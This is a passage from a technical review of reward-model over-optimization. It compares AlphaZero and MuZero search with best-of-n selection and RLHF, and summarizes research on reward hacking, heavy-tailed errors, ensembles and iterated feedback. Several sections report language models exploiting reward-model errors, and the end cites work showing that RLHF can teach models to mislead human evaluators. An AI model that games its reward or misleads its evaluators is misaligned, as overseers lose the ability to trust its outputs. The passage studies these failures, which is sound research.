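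MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also gave the trained program up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as it had searched in training, and in Go it still played as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. Superhuman play in Go therefore does not require exact rules inside the search. But MuZero still relied on them outside the search. It trained on real games whose winners were determined by the rules, and during play it started each search from the real position, so its model's mistakes could not accumulate from one move to the next.

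Work by Guei and colleagues makes it clearer how the search tolerates an inexact model. They trained small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari video games, and added a network that turned hidden states back into pictures of the board. The pictures grew blurrier the further ahead the model predicted. In one Gomoku search, the program kept simulating moves after Black had won, and White also completed a row of five, but the value estimate still favoured Black. Over 500 games, the value estimates remained accurate for about ten simulated moves past the end of the game, so the network had in effect learned a substitute for the rule that ends it.

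They also measured how much averaging helps. In Go, the model's estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and an average over 15 or 30 successive positions was much more accurate than a single estimate. In the video game Pong, averaging made no significant difference, apparently because the estimates were consistently too high or consistently too low. Many known faults of reward models seem more like the Pong case. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, averaging its scores over a hundred long answers does not reduce the error.

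More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in the video games Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that performance across 57 Atari games levelled off at around 100 simulations and then declined slightly. They suggested that the learned model was less accurate in the Atari games than in Go.

A study by He and colleagues examined where MuZero's model is accurate, using Breakout and two simple control tasks, but not Go. The control tasks were Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft). The model's predictions were very good a short way ahead but became worse further ahead, even when the program behaved as it usually did. They were also worse for sequences of actions that the program was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from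 early in training made large errors about the policies that the same program learned later. A search with the early model would have had trouble finding those better policies, because the model's predictions did not show that they were better.

He and colleagues then removed the policy's influence, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. To isolate the learned model, they also replaced the value network's estimates with random continuations played out inside that model. In Cart Pole this search worked to some extent, though far less well than with an exact simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. When they restored the policy, planning improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with what an exact simulator allowed. They concluded that the policy not only saves time but also steers the search towards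 actions that the model can predict.

Exact rules matter in both places, but more in some games than in others. In Go, training on real results gave MuZero a model good enough to search with, and the policy probably helped by keeping the search near familiar positions. An exact simulator makes a large difference when the learned model is weaker or the search strays from the program's usual play. An ordinary reward model used for best-of-n has neither advantage, since no exact rules are used to score its finished answers and it wasn't trained on final results. The language model may still give some of the protection that He and colleagues found in MuZero's policy, as long as it writes mostly ordinary answers, but that protection weakens as n grows.

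### AlphaGo trained on human preferences

In an August 2024 post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy imagined that DeepMind had trained AlphaGo the way developers train chatbots, using human preferences in place of the final results of games. People would look at pairs of Go boards and say which one they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, developers would train a reward model to imitate these judgments, and AlphaGo would learn to play moves that led to boards the model scored highly.

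Karpathy thought that training a game player against a reward model learned from people's comparisons of boards would fail for two reasons. The comparisons might be misleading, since people could like the look of a board that doesn't lead to a win. The second problem, which he considered much worse, was that training would soon lead to boards unlike any that people had compared. These boards would not be good, but the reward model would score them very highly. He reported the same problem in language models, which may answer many prompts with nonsense such as "The the the the the the" after too much training against a reward model. Developers therefore stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

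His two reasons call for different remedies. Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer board X to board Y, but the player who has X goes on to win only 30 percent of the time. A reward model that has learned the annotators' choices perfectly will score X about 1.4 higher than Y, while a value network that has learned the results perfectly will give X a value of −0.4. More data of the same kind brings each evaluator closer to its own target. More comparisons would therefore not correct the reward model's mistake about X, because the annotators make the same mistake and the model already predicts their choices correctly.

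The reward model makes a different kind of error when it overrates a board by chance, because it then mispredicts even the annotators, who would reject the board if they saw it. Value networks make errors of this kind too. A Go program can catch some of them by looking ahead and others by playing on and losing. AlphaGo would have kept part of this protection even with a reward model in place of its value network. If it still searched with the exact rules, it would find real wins and losses near the end of the game, but in the opening and midgame it would steer towards boards that people like.

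The contrast between predicting a fact and imitating a judgment is less clear than the example suggests. AlphaZero's value network predicts who will win when the program plays against itself, which may differ from who would win with perfect play and changes as the program improves. Still, the result of those games doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A reward model also predicts a fact, which answer an annotator will choose, but that choice is usually only a stand-in for what the developer wants to know, such as whether the answer is correct.

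Karpathy still considered human feedback useful on balance, and he did not think real rewards for language models were impossible in principle. He saw the difficulty as finding one for a summary, a joke or a vague question about a software problem. Developers have since trained language models on mathematics and programming tasks with answers that a program can check, but this does not provide a reward for jokes. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* links his position to an essay by Richard Sutton and David Silver, who argue that future systems will have to do more than copy human language and judgments.

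For some tasks, human judgment almost entirely determines whether an answer is good. If someone asks for a poem about paperclips, one of Karpathy's own examples, there may be no standard beyond whether readers like it. A reward model trained on readers' choices would have the right target, and only his other objection would remain. The model would have learned from the poems that people compared, and a hard enough search could still find a text that it rates above all of them but that no reader would enjoy.

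## Picking the best of many answers with a fixed reward model

The more often a language model writes answers that the reward model badly overrates, the less search it takes to find one. Suppose 1 answer in 100 is bad but scores higher than every good answer. Best-of-n then returns a bad answer whenever the n answers include one of these. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 1 percent at n = 1, 63 percent at n = 100, and nearly 100 percent at n = 1,000.

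At small n, the same reward model is useful. Suppose the quality of good answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the reward model ranks them perfectly, and a bad answer is worth −1. The expected quality of the returned answer is about 1.3 at n = 10 and peaks at about 1.35 near n = 17, but it drops to 0.3 at n = 100 and to −1 at n = 1,000. A developer who tested only up to n = 16 would see steady improvement.

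Best-of-n does not correct the errors of a fixed reward model. If the model scores one kind of answer too highly, it will do the same on the next prompt unless developers retrain it.

### The 2022 over-optimization curve

Researchers measure how hard best-of-n selects by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers it returns and the answers the language model writes on its own:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

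The formula for the divergence comes from ranking answers by score. An answer that scores higher than a fraction u of the language model's answers becomes n · u^(n−1) times as likely under best-of-n. At n = 100, the very highest-scoring answers become 100 times as likely, while an answer in the middle of the ranking has almost no chance. If no two answers tie, averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns gives the formula. The result does not depend on the reward model's accuracy, so at n = 100 the divergence is 3.6 whether the scores are perfect or random.

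Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this distance to chart over-optimization. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n against each small model and measured true quality with the large one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted a simple curve:

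true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. The peak is at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| n | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

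This decline is much gentler than the one in the opening example. A developer who used seven times the best n would lose only 5 percent of the gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted their results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a lower β. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons was no better than training once. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. With reinforcement learning, the curve had a different shape and the policy moved much further in KL for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

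These experiments treated the large reward model's scores as the truth. The curve therefore leaves out the errors people make when they label answers, such as preferring a Go position that looks good but loses. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the trend might break down for models that could.

### How later work refined the curve

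The 2022 study found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that the gain in true quality from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The second follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. A selection rule can do no better than pick the best relevant one among these, and the expected quality of the best of many random draws grows very slowly with their number. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further selection can only respond to noise.

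The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so comparing some answers gives no information about others. Real reward models generalize across answers, so the experiment is more persuasive than the theorem. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled the data, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the highest true reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

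For the smallest model, √log M fitted the peak closely (R² = 0.992), while a straight line in M fitted badly (0.571). The results did not clearly separate √log M from log M for that model, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger models, √log M fitted better when the labels were clean. Under either fit, extra data raises the peak slowly, since √log M grew by 40 percent while M grew 500-fold.

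*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, as the number of answers n grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This allows for the familiar rise and then fall, but also for a steady rise, a steady fall, or a fall followed by a rise.

The theorem as stated covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose answers are correct if their score lies between the 85th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then correct 10 percent of the time at n = 1, 41 percent at n = 10, 10 percent at n = 100, and 63 percent at n = 1,000. The result does hold if quality changes direction only once as the score rises. A developer who sees quality fall after n = 10 can't be sure it will keep falling, or that any later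 rise will last.

### Why the largest errors matter most

Two reward models can have the same average error and behave very differently under selection, because selection favours the largest errors. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an unrelated random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of any lead in score then reflects true quality, so an answer that scores 4 above average is expected to be 2 better than average. In this case, picking from more answers always raises the expected quality, but by only half as much as it raises the expected score.

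An error distribution has a heavy tail if very large errors, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. With such errors, an extreme score usually comes from an enormous error on an ordinary answer, so picking the highest-scoring of very many answers brings quality back towards the average. Quality falls below the average only if the errors favour bad answers, as in the opening example. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in their curves to something similar. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

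*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the tail of the error distribution also determines how well a KL penalty works in reinforcement learning. If the errors have a light tail, the best policy can reach arbitrarily high true quality as the penalty weakens. If they have a heavy tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no better than the starting model.

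A hypothetical example shows how a policy can do this with only a small penalty. Suppose the starting model writes a certain answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. A policy that gives this answer 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by 10 at a KL divergence of only 0.08. The other 99 percent of its outputs are no better than they were.

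Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with a light tail. This is encouraging for those models, but rare inputs are hard to find, so the search may have missed some with extreme scores. The researchers also expected that future sources of reward might have heavy-tailed errors.

Best-of-n has some protection here because it can make an answer at most n times as likely. At n = 1,000, the one-in-a-million answer would appear at most once in 1,000 prompts on average. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related limit: the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n for a class of distributions that allows fairly heavy tails but excludes the heaviest. This rules out the most severe failures possible with a KL penalty, but it limits only the score and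 does not guarantee that quality improves. In the opening example, no error needs to be large, because the bad answers only have to score slightly above the good ones and be common enough to turn up.

Papers use "heavy tail" in different ways. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), where scores lie between 0 and 1, it means that many answers score close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues use it to describe the errors rather than the scores themselves.

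### What the language model must already be able to write

Best-of-n can return only answers that the language model writes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures this limit with a coverage coefficient, C. It is the average, over a better policy's answers, of how many times more likely each answer is under that policy than under the language model, so a lower C means better coverage. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, and the language model gives it 1 percent of the time, C is 100.

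They prove that best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most the following amount, for rewards between 0 and 1 and up to constant factors:

C · log(1/ε) / n + √(n · ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. The bound applies once n is somewhat larger than C. The first term covers the risk of not drawing a good enough answer and shrinks as n grows. The second term covers the risk of choosing an overrated answer and increases with n. If the reward model in the opening example is wrong by 1 on 1 answer in 100, ε² is 0.01, and the second term reaches the full width of the reward scale at n = 100. The researchers constructed cases in which the loss grows at this rate.

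Good coverage therefore guarantees a small loss only at a well-chosen n. Even at the best n, best-of-n can have a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring C and constant factors. Best-of-n can also achieve a loss proportional to ε if no single answer is much more likely under the better policy than under the language model. Problems with right and wrong answers meet this stricter condition. If a language model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, then C is 5 for a policy that writes only the model's correct solutions, and no solution is more than five times as likely under that policy as under the model.

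Huang and colleagues propose a rule called inference-time pessimism. It accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far the answer's score exceeds a threshold, so the top-scoring answer is not always chosen. A separate setting controls how cautious the rule is, and at any value of that setting, the guarantee does not get worse as n grows. The best value depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know.

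They tested both rules with the small language model Phi-3-Mini, drawing 8,192 answers per problem. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder, competition-style ones. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, softer rule | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, softer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
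| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the three larger reward models, choosing the top answer out of 8,192 was still much better than not choosing at all, although the table doesn't show whether a smaller n would have done even better. The six current reward models that Yano and colleagues tested on mathematics and programming gave less consistent results as n grew. The comparison between the two rules is also biased towards the softer one, because the researchers picked its best setting for each case but kept best-of-n at 8,192. Many of the differences are within the margin of error.

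### Tuning n or selecting less sharply

The simplest response to over-optimization is to find the best n and draw no more answers than that. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm for this. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). At λ = 0 the pick is uniformly random, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

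In one experiment, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the reward model wrong only about the highest-scoring answers. When it was wrong about the top 5 percent, the tuned soft rule earned about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n from n = 50 onwards. They also trained small reward models using Coste and colleagues' method and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true reward rose and then fell, tuning n or λ kept it at its peak. Where following the reward model always lowered true reward, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the reward model.

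Tuning n requires true rewards for a sample of answers, from people or from a stronger and more expensive evaluator. It also assumes that later prompts resemble the ones used for tuning. Huang and colleagues point out that the safe n may differ between prompts, and a single setting can't adapt to that.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Suppose four of five models give answer A a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give answer B a score of 1.8. The averages are 2.2 and 1.8, so averaging favours A. Taking the lowest score favours B, by 1.8 to −1. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, A's score falls to 0.92 and B's stays at 1.8, so this rule also favours B.

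Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with ensembles of five reward models. Even at their largest n, they saw no over-optimization with the lowest score or the variance penalty, whether or not the training labels were noisy. Averaging over-optimized when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules still needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

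Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. The five models here had the same training data and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. Comparing their scores can expose errors that arise by chance in one training run. But if the annotators consistently preferred confident answers, all five models would probably learn to overrate them, so even the lowest score would be too high. Groups of language models acting as judges could have the same problem.

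### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A single reward model can also help detect unfamiliar answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on a language model's ordinary answers. The network predicts well for answers like those in its training data and badly for strange ones. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score, so an answer must be both highly rated and fairly familiar to be chosen.

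They trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K problems and used the OASST reward model to choose among up to 512 answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They tested it on GSM8K, on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult tasks outside mathematics. The table shows accuracy in percent at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
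|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. Accuracy still fell by 1.5 points from its peak, although the researchers describe the improvement as monotonic. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. By n = 512 on BigBench-Hard, adding the reward model's scores to the familiarity measure halved the accuracy.

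On one GSM8K problem, the penalty moved the answer that the reward model had scored highest out of 1,000 down to 996th place. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The answer explained every step at length but gave Raymond half of David's amount, so the difference between the two men came out as 50 pounds instead of 100. It also didn't follow the required format.

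The method assumes that good answers resemble ordinary ones, so it would penalize a correct but original proof and miss a common mistake written in the usual way. Part of its success may come from detecting answers in the wrong format. OASST is the weakest of the four reward models that Huang and colleagues tested, so the results show that caution can help with a poor reward model, but not how much it would help with a good one.

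### Verifier-guided search on mathematics

Researchers have tested searches that score partial solutions to math problems and drop the unpromising ones. The scores come from learned networks, which are called verifiers even though they make errors. An outcome verifier estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, much as a value network estimates the chance of winning a game. A process verifier judges whether each step is correct.

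Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared such a search, called beam search, with repeated sampling, in which a language model writes many independent solutions. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, writes eight possible next steps for each, and keeps the best of the results. They had both methods produce the same number of finished solutions and counted the problems for which each method produced at least one correct solution.

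The search did better than repeated sampling when it produced only one solution, but it fell behind as the number of solutions grew. The table shows the search's lead, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems, which range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. For each of the last two rows, the researchers left problems of the row's level out of the training data.

| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 solutions |
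|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With the outcome verifier, the deficit at 32 solutions grew steadily with difficulty and was larger still on unfamiliar problems. The process verifier's deficit was larger in almost every case, though it was slightly smaller at level 5 than at level 4. The researchers suspect that noisy training data may have contributed to the process verifier's worse results.

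To find the cause, they completed partial solutions many times to see which ones could still lead to the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of failed outcome-verifier searches, the search found workable partial solutions but discarded all of them at some step. Unlike AlphaZero's search, beam search can't return to a path it has dropped, so a bad early estimate does more damage.

Two small changes to the selection step helped. Choosing partial solutions at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised the chance of keeping a workable one by up to 12 percentage points. Completing each partial solution once and scoring the result also helped, even when the search used that score alone. The same verifier scored both the partial and the completed solutions, so it was apparently more accurate on completed ones.

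These results apply most directly where a reliable method can identify the correct solution afterwards, such as a checker for formal proofs. A user who needs one answer gets little from 32 solutions if only one is right, because they would still need an evaluator to find it. The researchers also used only 7-billion-parameter models, and did not test whether larger verifiers or more training data would close the gap.

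Doing without verification can also make results worse. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compared methods that use a correctness signal with methods that train a model to imitate successful solutions. They proved that the advantage of using the signal grows as √H when the maximum output length H and the amount of training data grow together. They assume that the language model already writes varied solutions and has a reasonable chance of writing one better than its own average.

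In their experiments on mathematics, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, the advantage of verification over imitation also grew with computing power. Some of the methods they count as verifier-based use the true right-or-wrong result as the signal, and others use a trained verifier that can be wrong. The results give developers a reason to use a verifier, but don't show how many answers a particular verifier can rank before its errors determine which one is picked.

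## Training data on the outputs that search prefers

In the middle of a game, AlphaZero's search depends almost entirely on the value network. Self-play trains that network on the kinds of positions the search prefers, because the search determines which positions come up. Each position is later labeled with the game's final result, which the rules determine.

### AlphaZero's training loop

The network starts with random weights. For every position in a self-play game, the program keeps the final result z (−1, 0 or +1) and π, the share of the search's visits that each move received. Training then changes the network's weights to reduce a loss, which Silver and colleagues define as

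(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value for the position, p(a) is the probability it gives to move a, θ stands for all its weights, and the sum covers the legal moves. The first term pulls v towards the result, the second pulls the move probabilities towards the visit shares, and the third discourages large weights. The constant c in the third term is unrelated to the one in the search formula.

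A single result is a poor guide to a position, because a player can win from a bad position if the opponent blunders later. But over many games, the first term, the squared error, is smallest when v equals the average result. Suppose the network gives 0.6 to a kind of position from which the program wins half its games and loses half. The squared error averages 1.36 at v = 0.6 and 1 at v = 0, so training moves the value towards zero.

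AlphaZero always generates games with its latest weights. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated them with the best player so far, and replaced that player only when a new one won 55 percent of the games between them. AlphaZero has no such test, so a correction to its network affects the next games it generates.

The loop also produces a lot of data. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. Each of the three runs took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions. The chess run lasted nine hours, which works out to about 1,400 games per second. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games and only 64 newer ones to train the network.

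### Why the opponent matters

The opponent in these games is a copy of the program, so it starts with the same misjudgment. If the network overrates a position for White, it probably underrates Black's chances there. But Black searches for its best move before each turn, and this search can find a winning reply even though the network misjudged the position. If it does, White loses, and the loss becomes a label on the overrated position. The reply also receives many visits, so the policy learns to propose it sooner in later games.

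The program adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the start of each search so that the search tries some moves the policy would otherwise neglect. But if neither copy ever finds the winning reply, White keeps winning and the results reinforce the mistake, as happened with some errors in Go programs.

A written answer has no such opponent, so unless someone examines it, training treats the reward model's score as correct.

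### What 500 results can show

Suppose we score a loss as 0 and a win as 1. From a certain kind of position the program wins half its games, so the true value is 0.5, but the evaluator says 0.8, an overestimate of 0.3. The position comes up in 5 percent of the next 10,000 games, which gives 500 results. The standard error of their average is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.02

The average will therefore almost certainly fall between 0.45 and 0.55, well below 0.8. Even 25 games would probably reveal the mistake, since the standard error would be 0.1. In 44 million games, a kind of position that appears only once in 100,000 games still produces 440 results.

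The search steers towards positions the network overrates, so it also concentrates the training labels there. As training lowers the network's estimates of those positions, the search reaches them less often, and more of the games go to whatever the network overrates next.

Suppose a language model invents a legal precedent in one answer in 100,000, and a developer fits a reward model to 10,000 comparisons between its answers. Those 20,000 answers probably include no invented precedent. If the reward model happens to overrate invented precedents, reinforcement learning may raise their share to 5 percent. The policy then produces 500 of them in every 10,000 answers, just as the Go program produced 500 games, but none of them has a label, so the reward model's scores for them are extrapolated from other answers.

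### When an answer has only one label

A reward model can also go wrong when an output has very few labels. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the third option has a 27 percent chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the reward model fits the data best by placing the third option infinitely far above the first. A policy trained on these scores learns to choose the third option, whose true reward is 0.

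More comparisons solve this problem. With 25, the chance that the third option wins a majority is below 1 percent. With 500, the estimated difference between the two rewards would be about 1, give or take 0.1.

Two methods use no new labels. Zhu and colleagues gradually replace the recorded choices with the reward model's own probabilities as training proceeds. This changes little for pairs that annotators compared often, but the model largely ignores pairs they compared rarely, so a single odd choice no longer produces an extreme score. Ackermann and Ishida (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to write. Reward models retrained this way on summarization and chatbot data produced better policies than standard methods did. But if the old data contains no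 invented precedents, there are no such examples to reweight, and Zhu and colleagues' smoothing cannot determine the quality of answers that no annotator has judged.

### Repeating human feedback in rounds

Developers can imitate the self-play loop more closely by asking people to compare the current policy's answers, retraining the reward model on their choices, training the policy again, and repeating the process. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests how much this reduces over-optimization.

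The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labelers and supplied the true score. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the large model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most experiments eight times with different random seeds and measured scores on 2,000 new instructions.

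After one round, the true score showed the familiar rise and fall, dropping below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the small reward model's scores were much closer to the true scores. When each round restarted from the original model, the true score also stayed positive even at high divergence.

Wolf and colleagues also varied what they carried over from earlier rounds.

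| Carried over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling all rounds worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference between most options at 70 million parameters; average and lowest scores improved most at 160 million |
| Starting policy | Original model, latest policy, or a blend of policies | Restarting from the original model was most reliable |

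Pooling adds fresh comparisons and also enlarges the data set, from 1,000 comparisons in round one to about 4,000 in round four. Training on only the latest round helps separate these two effects. It kept the number of comparisons at 1,000 and still prevented the collapse seen after round one, so where the labels came from mattered as well as how many there were. The further gain from pooling fits the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that more data reduces over-optimization.

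Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth, whatever the researchers carried over from one round to the next. More rounds might not remove it. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if optimizing against it and then retraining it on the resulting answers would leave it unchanged. A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions. One condition is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers, and reinforcement learning does not generally meet it.

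The experiment was also much smaller than AlphaZero's training. Four rounds produced 4,000 labels, or about one for every 11,000 of AlphaZero's chess games, and the policy took thousands of steps between rounds. Such long gaps between corrections may be harmful. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead of restarting, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. AlphaZero never restarts its network, perhaps because it corrects errors before they grow large.

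### Richer feedback and its limits

A developer can also stop more often and collect more information each time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and wrote a detailed critique of each output before scoring it.

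Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. When the weaker models graded the outputs without learning from the expert, training recovered only 8 percent of the gain for stories and 39 percent for plans before quality began to fall. Ye and Benton then fine-tuned the graders every few hundred steps on the expert's critiques of new outputs. This recovered the full gain with a third as many expert judgments for stories and a tenth as many for plans.

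They also trained a grader for stories on the expert's numerical scores alone, with as much data as the most successful version. Each update brought it back into agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but the policy over-optimized again within 200 steps. The labels were recent and covered the right outputs, yet they said too little about why a story was good. AlphaZero also learns values from a single number per game, but it has tens of millions of them. (Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.)

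Retraining can even reinforce errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) points out that ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed and ignores how the policy's current outputs will change the reward model later. In the paper's simulation, the reward model was a small network repeatedly retrained on the exact true scores of the latest 50 outputs. The policy first moved towards the best output and then drifted away from it.

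The collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger one could do much better. Accurate labels on current outputs are therefore not enough if the evaluator cannot learn from them. AlphaZero's policy training also does not account for how its games affect the next value network. It improves anyway, possibly because its network is large enough for these games and its opponent exploits bad positions.

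Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction to the policy's objective. The simplest form of the correction adds a multiple of the latest change in the reward model's score, so an output whose score has just fallen from 3 to 2 receives a further deduction. They tested a version on a language model with a billion parameters, using another model to compare answers to 817 questions. Leaving out ties, the corrected policy won 55 percent of the comparisons, by 242 to 201. It won 63 percent when the correction could use the stand-in labeler's actual preferences.

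### What human labelers change

Like those of Gao and colleagues, these experiments on repeated feedback used a stand-in for people and counted its judgments as correct. The stand-in also cost very little to consult.

Human labels are much more expensive than game results. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid evaluators $3 for each correct judgment of an answer about a story and $1.50 for each wrong one, and allowed three minutes per judgment. At these rates, 500 judgments would cost at most $1,500 and take up to 25 hours. Labeling each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games would cost up to $132 million and take up to 2.2 million hours. Developers may need far fewer labels, since 500 on the right kind of answer can expose a large error, but they have to know which answers to have labeled.

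The second difference is that an optimized answer may mislead the person who labels it. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people to judge answers about long stories and 10 students to judge computer programs. The students had ten minutes for each program. Evaluators saw outputs from language models before and after reinforcement learning but did not know which were which. For stories, the reward came from either a general reward model trained on chatbot preferences or one trained on judgments of similar answers. For programs, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests.

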